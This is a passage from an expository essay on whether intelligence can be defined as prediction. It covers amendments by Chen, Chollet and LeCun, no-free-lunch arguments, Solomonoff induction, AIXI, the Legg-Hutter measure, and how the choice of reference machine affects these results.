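The amendment adds a claim about the function a system computes, but not about its favoured patterns or its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares address the parts explicitly by comparing intelligence to an engine. We define an engine as something that converts other energy into motion, because a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little else in common. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise see little in common between the insides of the stock market, a human brain and the chess program Stockfish. On their definition,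 anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, so a lookup table of good actions would qualify.

They also deny that real AI systems must have separate modules for prediction and steering. A very good predictor may have to design experiments, obtain equipment and decide what to think about next, all of which is steering. If so, pure forecasters are rarer than they seem. A weather model seems to be a pure forecaster only because people do the steering for it, by deciding where to put the instruments.

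### Adding benefit

Chen requires a system to benefit from its predictions as well as make them, and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. In one of his examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out when demand is high. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, although both made the same forecast.

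The gain must come from the prediction, so luck doesn't count. But wealth might, since someone with no savings could have had the same idea about the presses and been unable to pay for it. Gamez's objection about brains and brawn applies here too. Someone also has to decide what counts as a benefit under Chen's definition. Chen accepts some subjectivity here, and mentions an animal licking its wound, which looks intelligent to observers who think licking heals and unintelligent to those who think it infects. For a laundry robot, he proposes asking it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then measuring how wet they are at the end, but someone still has to decide how to convert that wetness into bits of prediction.

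Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Chen also makes claims about internal processes. He divides the ability to benefit, which he calls gainability, into thinking up possible actions and valuing the states they lead to. He also distinguishes spontaneous prediction, which involves simulating the future without an outside trigger and revising probabilities as new evidence comes in, from reactive prediction, which relies on fast pattern recognition, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Because Chen thinks current AI systems mostly react, he declines to call them intelligent. That seems too harsh even for chess programs, which try out lines of play and evaluate the resulting positions before choosing a move.

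### Scoring the learning instead of the result

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. As Chen describes the proposal, to compare systems fairly, we give them the same prior knowledge and hardware and then measure how efficiently they learn. The lookup table does badly on this test because its programmers put in all its knowledge beforehand, and without the stored conversations it can't learn to reply.

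Chen objects that children learn faster than adults, so people would become less intelligent as they grew up. A defender could answer that adults learn many things faster because of what they already know, but the comparison is supposed to exclude prior knowledge. Chen also objects that learning curves can cross. Suppose one learner loses 10 bits at the start and 0.2 bits on each item after that, and another loses 30 bits at the start and 0.1 bits on each item after that. The first has the lower total loss until item 200 and the second has the lower total after that, so their ranking depends on how long the test lasts.

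As this example suggests, we can express much of Chollet's idea as prediction by adding up log loss from the first observation. His amendment therefore concerns which patterns a system favours, but only the choice of tasks determines which inductive bias it rewards. Chollet makes such a choice, since according to Chen he wants to measure a specifically human-like form of intelligence, with humans as the benchmark.

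### LeCun on what to predict

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, agrees that prediction is central but thinks most systems predict the wrong thing. In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn models of the world from sensory input and use them to plan. He says in InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models* that a model which tries to generate every detail of the future will fail because the world is unpredictable. In its March 2026 launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company acknowledges that generating the future has been "astonishingly successful" for language but argues that it works badly on camera and sensor data.

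LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets it out, an encoder *f* turns the current observation *x* and a later observation *y* into representations, which are shorter lists of numbers. A predictor *g* then estimates the later representation from the earlier one:

$$z_x=f(x),\qquad z_y=f(y),\qquad \hat z_y=g(z_x,c),\qquad \text{loss}=d(\hat z_y,z_y)$$

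Here *c* is further information, such as the action the system takes, and *d* measures the distance between the estimate and the actual representation. In a video of a street, the encoder can keep the position of an approaching car and leave out the movement of each leaf.

The leaves would not make log loss on the raw video rank predictors wrongly. If nobody can predict the flutter, it adds the same number of bits to every good predictor's loss, and the one that also foresees the car still scores better. LeCun's argument is about learners with limited capacity, which may use most of it on leaves.

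But a system that shapes its own target can make that target trivial to predict. If the encoder gives every observation the same representation, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes preventing it as a central challenge in training these models. Collapse is a practical example of the vacuity argument. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists two standard remedies, an extra penalty during training and a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Designers add these requirements because accurate prediction alone does not rule out collapse.

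There is some evidence that JEPA works. *LeWorldModel* reports a small model (15 million parameters) that performs competitively on simulated control tasks and plans up to 48 times faster than rivals built on much larger pretrained models. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study of video models in which training to predict, rather than to reconstruct the image, made the internal representations informative about actions. *Value-guided action planning* calls earlier results in planning promising but limited. The evidence supports JEPA as a method for control, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system has to work this way.

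LeCun makes the most specific claims about structure of anyone discussed here. He proposes an inductive bias, which is to ignore unpredictable detail, and he also specifies parts. His slides from April 2026 describe a modular system in which a world model predicts the outcomes of imagined actions and a search procedure looks for actions that accomplish the task (LeCun, 2026). At a Paris conference in June, he said that such systems might reach human-level intelligence, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). But none of this follows from defining intelligence as prediction, and LeCun doesn't define it that way. He tells Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that the "true property of intelligence" is solving new problems without having been trained to solve them. His architecture is a theory about how to build something that can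 do this, and it could be wrong.

### Minds for which prediction might not matter

These amendments all keep prediction and add to it, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that prediction belongs in a definition meant to cover every possible mind. He accepts that prediction and reward are closely tied to intelligence in humans and animals. He questions extending this link to minds far beyond ours, as researchers do when they measure intelligence by closeness to AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent. Goertzel suggests that a superintelligence might not experience time as a linear flow, so predicting the future might be only partly relevant to it. Seeking reward might likewise be a habit of young minds that live with scarcity. He mentions the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which seems intelligent although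 it is hard to say what it wants.

Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they don't work as a counterexample because he doesn't describe anything such a mind would do intelligently without anticipating the results. He also quotes a more concrete comment from Matt Mahoney, who had earlier proposed text compression as a test for AI. Mahoney says that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, and that their intelligence doesn't seem related to prediction.

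Evolution is the hardest of the three cases for a defender of the definition. It produced eyes and wings without forecasting anything, at least in the ordinary sense. Treating a population's genes as predictions about which traits will survive would make any process that keeps what works a predictor. A defender may do better to deny that evolution is intelligent, or to limit the definition to systems that receive observations and can give probabilities for the next one.

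## Theorems on universal induction: what Solomonoff's predictor adds

If we define intelligence as prediction, we can score two systems once the next observation arrives. A simple counting argument shows why we can't use the definition to determine beforehand which is the better learner.

### No free lunch

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. So far we have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, because the rule *f₁*(*x*) = *x* fits everything so far. Another rule fits just as well:

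$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

Here "mod 19" means the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so *f₂* agrees with *f₁* on all three observations. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 more than a multiple of 19, so *f₂* predicts 9.

Each of the 16 numbers we haven't seen could turn into any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. One nineteenth of them turn 0 into 0, one nineteenth turn it into 9, and so on for every other value. In any finite problem with *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit, and they divide evenly among the *k* predictions for any new input. Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

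Suppose two learners are scored by log loss. The first gives 0, the value *f₁* predicts, a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the other 18 values. The second gives every value 1/19. The first loses 0.15 bits if the true rule is *f₁* and 7.5 if it is *f₂*, while the second loses 4.25 either way. Averaged over all the rules that fit, the first loses 7.1 bits, so the second does better on that average even though it has learned nothing.

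Coming from a small family of rules isn't enough to justify preferring *f₁* to *f₂*. There are only 361 straight-line rules of the form *a₁x* + *a₀*, compared with 130,321 cubic ones, and statistical learning theory supports choosing from the smaller family up to a point, since a rule chosen from a small family will probably do about as well on new data as on old. But *f₂* also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a₁x* + *a₀*. Someone made up that family after seeing the data, and it looks that way, but Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why the straight lines look more natural, unless we already prefer them. A low degree isn't always a good sign either. Rounding down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very poorly.

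The fact that straight lines have usually worked before doesn't favour them either, unless we already assume that future problems will resemble past ones. Even if we learned the whole rule in every past problem, we can treat each problem as a single observation and apply the same count to the series of problems. Among the ways the series could continue, every possible rule for the next problem comes up equally often.

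The argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule, in a world where a creature survives the day only if its rule leaves that day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contains all rules in equal proportions, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive those three days lives through the fourth, which is no better than chance. Selection helps only if the first creatures were more likely to have some rules than others. They suggest that this was true of real life, because molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

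People and machines plainly do learn, and none of this shows otherwise. The count gives equal weight to every rule, including quintillions that look like random noise, and nobody has to accept that weighting. Sterkenburg points out that no-free-lunch results depend on what we count as successful learning, and that some weak standards allow a free lunch. But anyone who wants to call one learner better than another before seeing the data needs an inductive bias.

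### Building the universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias for a learner that might have to predict anything. The construction has five steps.

1. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and ask for the probability of each possible next digit.
2. Take every program that turns the digits so far into probabilities for the next one. One such program always answers 1/2. Another might simulate the weather.
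3. Give a program that is *ℓ* bits long a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.
4. Multiply each program's probability by its weight and add up the results. This gives the mixture.
5. After each digit, multiply every program's weight by the probability it gave to that digit. Programs that predicted well gain influence relative to the rest, and a program that gave the digit zero probability drops out for good.

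If *νᵢ*(*x*) is the probability that program *i* gives to a whole string *x*, and *wᵢ* is its starting weight, the mixture is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

and its probability that the next digit is 1 is *ξ*(*x*1)/*ξ*(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* with a 1 added. This ratio is ordinary conditional probability, and it does the reweighting in step 5 automatically. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives an equivalent description: feed a universal computer a program made of random coin tosses, and *ξ*(*x*) is the probability that its output begins with *x*. Some random programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1.

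The weights are closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which for a string *x* is

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}$$

where *U* is the reference machine, *p* is a program, and *ℓ*(*p*) is the program's length in bits. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n*, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. Since short programs dominate the mixture, *ξ*(*x*) is roughly 2 to the power of −*K*(*x*), and simple strings start out far more probable than irregular ones.

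### Why the mixture's regret stays small

The main theorem takes one line to prove. All the terms in the sum for *ξ*(*x*) are positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, *wᵢνᵢ*(*x*). Therefore

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\nu_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is program *i*'s. The mixture's regret relative to program *i* is therefore at most log₂(1/*wᵢ*). If the weight is 2⁻ˡ, this bound is *ℓ*, the program's length in bits. The bound holds for all strings of any length, with no assumption about where they came from.

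A small mixture illustrates the bound. It gives a fair coin a weight of 1/2, the rule "all zeros" 1/4, and the rule "alternate 0 and 1" 1/8. The remaining 1/8 belongs to longer programs, which we leave out. Including them could only lower the mixture's loss. Suppose the digits are 01010101.

| Digit | Mixture's probability for it | Total loss so far | Coin's share of the weight afterwards | "All zeros" | "Alternate" |
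|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: 0 | 0.63 | 0.68 bits | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2nd: 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 bits | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 3rd: 0 | 0.75 | 2.42 bits | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 4th: 1 | 0.83 | 2.68 bits | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 8th: 1 | 0.98 | 2.98 bits | 2% | 0% | 98% |

The alternating rule predicted every digit with certainty and lost nothing. The mixture lost 2.98 bits, just under the bound of log₂ 8 = 3. Most of that loss came from the first two digits, before the evidence favoured the alternating rule. The mixture now gives a 0 in the ninth place a probability of 0.99. If the digits had been 01101000 instead, the first three would have ruled out both fixed rules. The mixture would have lost 9 bits and the coin 8, a regret of exactly 1 bit, the bound for a weight of 1/2.

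A predictor with a program of 1,000 bits can never beat the full mixture by more than 1,000 bits. Over a million digits, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per digit. The guarantee is much weaker against predictors that contain a lot of information. If a program contains ten billion bits of facts about the world, the bound only limits its advantage to ten billion bits, which is too large to be useful on a short test.

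The mixture can also be read as an answer to the vacuity argument, which depended on the freedom to choose a source. Suppose the source draws a program at random, with probability equal to the program's weight, and outputs the digits that program produces. These outputs have exactly the mixture's probabilities, so by the earlier proof no predictor has a lower expected log loss on this source than the mixture. Adopting the mixture as the standard of good prediction therefore amounts to picking this one source for everybody. Many systems score badly on it, so the definition is no longer vacuous.

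It also breaks the tie between 0 and 9. A program for *f₁* only has to return its input. A program for *f₂* also has to store something equivalent to the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which takes about 13 bits. If this makes the program 13 bits longer, its starting weight is 8,192 times smaller. Both programs gave every observation a probability of 1, so the observations don't change that ratio. The preference for 0 over 9 comes entirely from the starting weights, and a reference machine with *f₂* built in could reverse it.

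### What the preference for short programs contributes

Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the theorem. The proof requires only that each program have some positive weight. If we reshuffled the weights so that some long programs had the largest ones, every program would still have a bound, though with a different constant. The same is true of a second theorem, that if a computable source generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge with probability 1 on the source's true probabilities. In his view, the mixture is reliable because it leaves out no computable source, and it isn't clear what Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, adds.

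He seems to be right about the long run. There are infinitely many programs and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so some programs must get more weight than others. The theorems don't determine which programs those should be, but in the short run that choice determines what the learner expects, as it did with 0 and 9. Writers of intelligence tests also make such a choice. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that test writers want 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58.

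### AIXI: the mixture applied to actions

AIXI, Hutter's theory of agents, uses the mixture to choose actions. In each cycle the agent takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. In cycle *k* AIXI picks its action by this formula:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

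The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program that represents a possible environment. Running *q* on the reference machine *U* with the actions *a₁* to *aₘ* produces a series of observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular series, including everything the agent has already seen. The bracket is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, *m*. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over what the agent might see next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. Finally, "arg max" returns the best action instead of its value.

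The guarantee for predictors doesn't carry over to agents. In Hutter's two environments from earlier, the first action decides whether the agent gets rewards forever or never. If the program for the environment that rewards 0 is one bit shorter than the program for the one that rewards 1, AIXI gives the first environment twice the weight and chooses 0. If the agent is in the second environment, it then never gets a reward, whereas a bad bias adds only a limited number of bits to a predictor's loss. Hutter acknowledged in 2009 that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of optimality, and that its convergence results were much weaker than those for prediction.

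### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turn the same ingredients into a score for any agent:

$$\Upsilon(\pi):=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *π* is the agent, which we describe by the probability of each action after each possible history. *E* is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. For each environment *μ*, *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward there. The score Υ (upsilon) is an average of these expected rewards that gives simpler environments more weight. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* shows that Υ equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment, the Solomonoff mixture extended to include actions. Using this one environment to score every agent is like choosing one source for every predictor.

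The weight halves with each extra bit of program length, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess, below a very simple learner that does better than acting at random in almost every environment. The learner just keeps a table of which action brought reward after each observation.

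More capable agents do better by exploiting patterns that the table doesn't capture. In one environment, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it has to remember its last action. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle. Sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting for two cycles, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will usually stay at the bottom.

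The measure also favours learning a simple pattern over guessing luckily. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Saying yes wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, and would then score higher in that one game. Across all environments, the player who learned the pattern does better on average, because "yes always pays" has a shorter program than "yes always pays except in round 13".

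A high score doesn't always require good prediction. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent can do perfectly there with no idea what it will observe next. The measure is based on reward, and prediction counts only when it helps the agent get more of it.

AIXI has the highest possible score, but this doesn't independently support either idea, because Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match the AIXI equations. They are also unsure where people would rank, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they allow that some learning algorithms might come close to us or beat us. A measure that ranked people below a simple algorithm would do badly on Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use. Legg and Veness (2011) explain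 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test isn't straightforward, so it is hard to check where people would rank.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. A critic who drops these weights has to choose others, because an average over infinitely many environments can't count them all equally. The dispute is therefore about which inductive bias a definition of intelligence should reward.

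### What the theory specifies

Anyone who adopts universal induction accepts four assumptions about the ideal learner. It receives a single stream of observations and can use all of it. Its hypotheses are computable but can still involve chance, since a program can assign a probability of one half to heads even though no program can list the coin tosses in advance. It gives shorter programs more weight. It has unlimited computing power, so a program that needs a billion years to produce the next digit gets the same weight as one of the same length that needs a second.

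The list doesn't include concepts, separate modules, or different kinds of memory. It also doesn't include a method of searching for good programs, because the mixture contains all of them from the start. Legg and Hutter state that their measure "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". It would apply equally to an algorithm that printed the digits of a square root as its actions or to a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

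AIXI comes closer to describing the parts of an intelligent system. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) says that AIXI stores its whole history, and that the alternating "max" and sum in its formula amount to a search through every possible future up to the end of its lifetime. But the formula only defines which action is best, so a machine that arrived at the same actions without such a search would satisfy it equally well.

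### Are the missing faculties implicit in the programs?

Hutter argues that AIXI has all or most of the properties an intelligent agent should have, although few of them appear in its formula. Some, like planning, are built in, but he says the majority "have to be emergent". AIXI's knowledge consists of the short programs that model its experience, and any ontology (a division of the world into kinds of things) "is implicit in these programs". Logic isn't built in either, but AIXI might learn to reason logically if this brought in more reward. Hutter compares this emergence with physics, where a few laws give rise to all of chemistry, and with fractals, where repeating the step *z* → *z*² + *c* produces endlessly detailed pictures.

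We can learn little about AIXI's structure from this claim. Suppose two programs in the mixture make identical predictions about everything, but one represents the world as moving objects and the other uses equations that don't refer to objects. Only the sum of their weights affects the mixture's predictions, so we could give all of that weight to either program without changing anything AIXI does. The theory therefore doesn't determine which ontology AIXI has. The preference for short programs narrows the possibilities a little, since Block's table of conversations would get almost no weight if a much shorter program gave the same replies, but it doesn't determine how the short programs work.

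Hutter's claim would also be true whatever the programs contained. The shortest programs for predicting a street scene might represent cars and people, or nothing we could recognize, and either way their ontology would be implicit in them. If the observations were just 0101 repeated forever, the shortest program would have almost no ontology. What emerges depends on the source and on facts about short programs that the theory leaves open, so the claim doesn't specify what structure the programs have.

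This makes it a research programme, and Hutter largely presents it as one. He says that how the various kinds of memory emerge "has not yet been explored", that AIXI's creativity still needs a proof or at least an example, and that it would be interesting to show that logic emerges. Even for prediction, a key ingredient of AIXI, he reports only weak results about how well AIXI predicts when it is rewarded for being right. His comparison with fractals is too optimistic, because nobody can run AIXI and look at its memory the way anyone with a computer can repeat *z* → *z*² + *c* and look at the picture.

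People can run approximations of AIXI. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. This is good evidence that a single general method can acquire quite different skills. But its designers chose the method's parts, which include a prediction technique from data compression and a planning algorithm that had succeeded at the board game Go. Hutter suggests adding long-term memory and better planning heuristics as future improvements. Engineers would therefore have to add memory to the working program, even though the AIXI formula has no such component.

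### Bare prediction and universal induction compared

| Sense of structure | Bare prediction | Universal induction |
|---|---|---|
| Function the system computes | Fixed once someone picks a source, but only in situations that the source presents | Fixed for every possible history, once someone picks a reference machine |
| Inductive bias | Not specified | Prefers short programs |
| Internal parts and representations | Not specified | Not specified |

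Solomonoff's mixture makes a large difference to the function. It gives a definite probability to each value after the observations at 4, 8 and 11, and after every other possible string of digits, and nobody has to name a source. We could measure how far an actual system differs from this ideal by adding up its regret.

The difference in inductive bias produces this. It shows mainly when data are scarce, because two mixtures with very different weights both converge on the probabilities of a computable source.

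We learn almost nothing about an intelligent system's internal parts from universal induction, because a device could make the mixture's predictions without containing anything like a list of programs. Solomonoff's theory does give a precise preference among hypotheses, but that preference depends on the machine we use to measure their length.

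## Theorems on the reference machine: how much of the added content is a matter of choice

Solomonoff's mixture gives a probability to every possible next observation, but only once someone has chosen a reference machine, which determines how long each program is. Any of infinitely many universal computers can serve as that machine. Critics of prediction-based definitions complained that anyone could rig the ranking by choosing the source. If people can choose the machine just as freely, Solomonoff's theory may only have replaced one way of rigging the ranking with another.

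### The invariance theorem

The usual reassurance is a theorem about translation. Suppose *U* and *V* are both universal computers. Then *U* can run a translator, a program that makes it behave exactly like *V*. If we put the translator in front of any program for *V*, we get a program for *U* with the same output. So for every string *x*,

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

where *c* is the length of the translator, which doesn't depend on *x*. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with *U* and *V* swapped and a different constant. The mixtures for the two machines are tied together in the same way, so neither can have more than a fixed number of bits of regret relative to the other, on any data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that when a program generates the digits without any randomness, changing the machine changes the bound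 on wrong predictions only by a constant.

How reassuring this is depends on whether we choose the machines or the string first. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per digit approaches zero as the strings get longer. But Sterkenburg points out that if we start with a fixed string, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

For example, suppose a novel can't be printed by any program shorter than a million bits on an ordinary machine *U*. We can build a universal machine *V* on which the program "1" prints the novel, and a 0 followed by any program for *U* does what that program does on *U*. No string is more than one bit more complex on *V* than on *U*, but the novel's complexity falls from at least a million bits to one. Someone who saw only the complexities of a few other texts would hardly notice that *V* was unusual.

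### One string, two predictions

In the previous section's small mixture, a fair coin had a weight of 1/2, "all zeros" 1/4, and "alternate 0 and 1" 1/8. We now use an unusual reference machine, on which the rule "01010101, then only ones" has a program short enough for a weight of 1/8, while "alternate 0 and 1" needs a 30-bit program and so has a weight of 2⁻³⁰. The coin and "all zeros" keep their weights, and we again leave out the longer programs.

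After the digits 01010101, both mixtures have lost 2.98 bits, so their past losses don't distinguish them. But the ordinary mixture assigns a probability of 0.992 to the ninth digit being 0, while the odd one assigns the same probability to it being 1. Suppose the digits keep alternating.

| Digits seen | Ordinary mixture's probability for the correct next digit | Its total loss so far | Odd mixture's probability for the correct next digit | Its total loss so far |
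|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.992 | 2.98 bits | 0.008 | 2.98 bits |
| 9 | 0.996 | 2.99 bits | 0.500 | 10.0 bits |
| 20 | 1.000 | 3.00 bits | 0.501 | 21.0 bits |
| 29 | 1.000 | 3.00 bits | 0.750 | 29.0 bits |
| 40 | 1.000 | 3.00 bits | 1.000 | 30.0 bits |

The odd mixture loses 7 bits on the ninth digit, which eliminates "then only ones". It treats the next twenty digits much like coin tosses, because "alternate" started with so little weight. The coin's weight halves with every digit, equals that of "alternate" at the 29th, and is smaller from the 30th. In the end the odd mixture has lost 27 bits more than the ordinary one, because it gave "alternate" a starting weight of 2⁻³⁰ instead of 2⁻³. Averaged over a million digits, 27 bits is negligible, but the difference in starting weights determines how someone using the mixture would bet on the ninth digit.

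*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a similar pair of rules, "all zeros" and "ten zeros, then ones". In Python, the first takes two lines and the second takes a longer program with a counter. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the first rule needs the longer program. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. "Green" looks simpler to us, but it would be the more complicated term in a language that had "grue" among its basic words.

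### What a bad machine does to an agent

A predictor with an odd reference machine makes a limited number of extra errors and then recovers. Leike and Hutter, who describe their results as "entirely negative", prove that AIXI, the agent that chooses its actions with Solomonoff's mixture, may never recover.

Leike and Hutter construct a dogmatic prior from any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that is indistinguishable from the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

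While the agent obeys, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no observation changes the ratio of 100 to 1. If the agent deviates, its expected reward is at most 1/101 of the maximum, because it thinks hell is 100 times as probable as the alternative. So it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward from that. It could discover its mistake only by disobeying once, and the low expected reward keeps it from trying.

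Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a rule that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get half of them right. This doesn't happen if the agent maximizes only its next reward, because it then ignores any predicted loss of later rewards.

An agent in this state may still be a good predictor in the ordinary sense. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own behaviour converges on the truth while it keeps behaving that way, but it doesn't learn what would happen if it did something else. This fault would therefore not affect the agent's score under a definition that counts only forecasts of what it actually observes, but would lower it under one that includes steering.

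They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* actions. Suppose every action is a choice between two buttons. The new machine reads the first *m* bits of each program as a list of instructions for swapping the buttons, one bit per action, and then runs the rest of the program as usual. All the lists have equal weight, so for every program that rewards pressing left, there is another of equal weight with the buttons swapped. The agent therefore expects the same reward from anything it does, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

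The Legg-Hutter measure, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, has the same problem. If we build AIXI with a suitably dogmatic prior from one machine and score it on another, its score can be as close as we like to the lowest possible. We can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure's machine so that nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and agents that start differently score close to 1. Any computable rule of behaviour, including "do nothing", scores very close to the maximum on some machine.

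Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that doesn't involve weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other agent does too. If a rival does better in some environment, there is another environment that matches that one until the two agents first act differently, and then rewards the original agent and punishes the rival. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

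They suggest making the agent explore more than AIXI does. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually does as well on average as the best possible agent, whichever reference machine is used. But it has to try actions that it already believes to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so few engineers would accept this way of removing the dependence on the machine.

### Dominance instead of simplicity

If "short" depends on the machine, what does the preference for short programs contribute? Sterkenburg had already pointed out that the regret bound requires only that the weights be positive, and a representation theorem strengthens his case.

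When a fair coin decides each bit of a random program, every four-bit program has a weight of 1/16. With a bent coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the program 1111 has a weight of about 0.66 and the program 0000 has a weight of 0.0001. But if we consider all universal machines together, the two coins produce exactly the same set of predictors. So does any other computable source of random bits, provided it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Defining the predictors as mixtures of all the programs' predictions, with any computable positive weights, also gives the same set.

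So if we can describe a predictor as favouring short programs, we can also describe it without mentioning length. All these descriptions share dominance, meaning that for each program, the mixture gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the program gives it. The convergence theorem relies on dominance, so Sterkenburg attributes the mixture's reliability to dominance rather than simplicity.

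The theorem is about the whole set of predictors. Each machine still has a definite bias, as the two predictions for the ninth digit show, but we learn very little by calling that bias a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language, because any assignment of probabilities has a matching code. They conclude that "simplicity" has become a catch-all word for whatever we happen to prefer.

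### Why no computable predictor is universal

The mixture is at least universal in the sense that it eventually learns any pattern a program can produce. In a 1963 critique of Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no predictor a computer can run has this property.

1. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and ask it for the probability that the first digit is 1.
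2. If the probability is less than 1/2, make the first digit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Show the predictor that digit, ask about the next one, and choose it in the same way. Repeat forever.

The predictor never gives the digit that comes up a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on each digit. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and choose each digit this way. That program, used as a predictor, loses nothing. After a million digits, the original predictor's regret is therefore at least a million bits, and it keeps growing.

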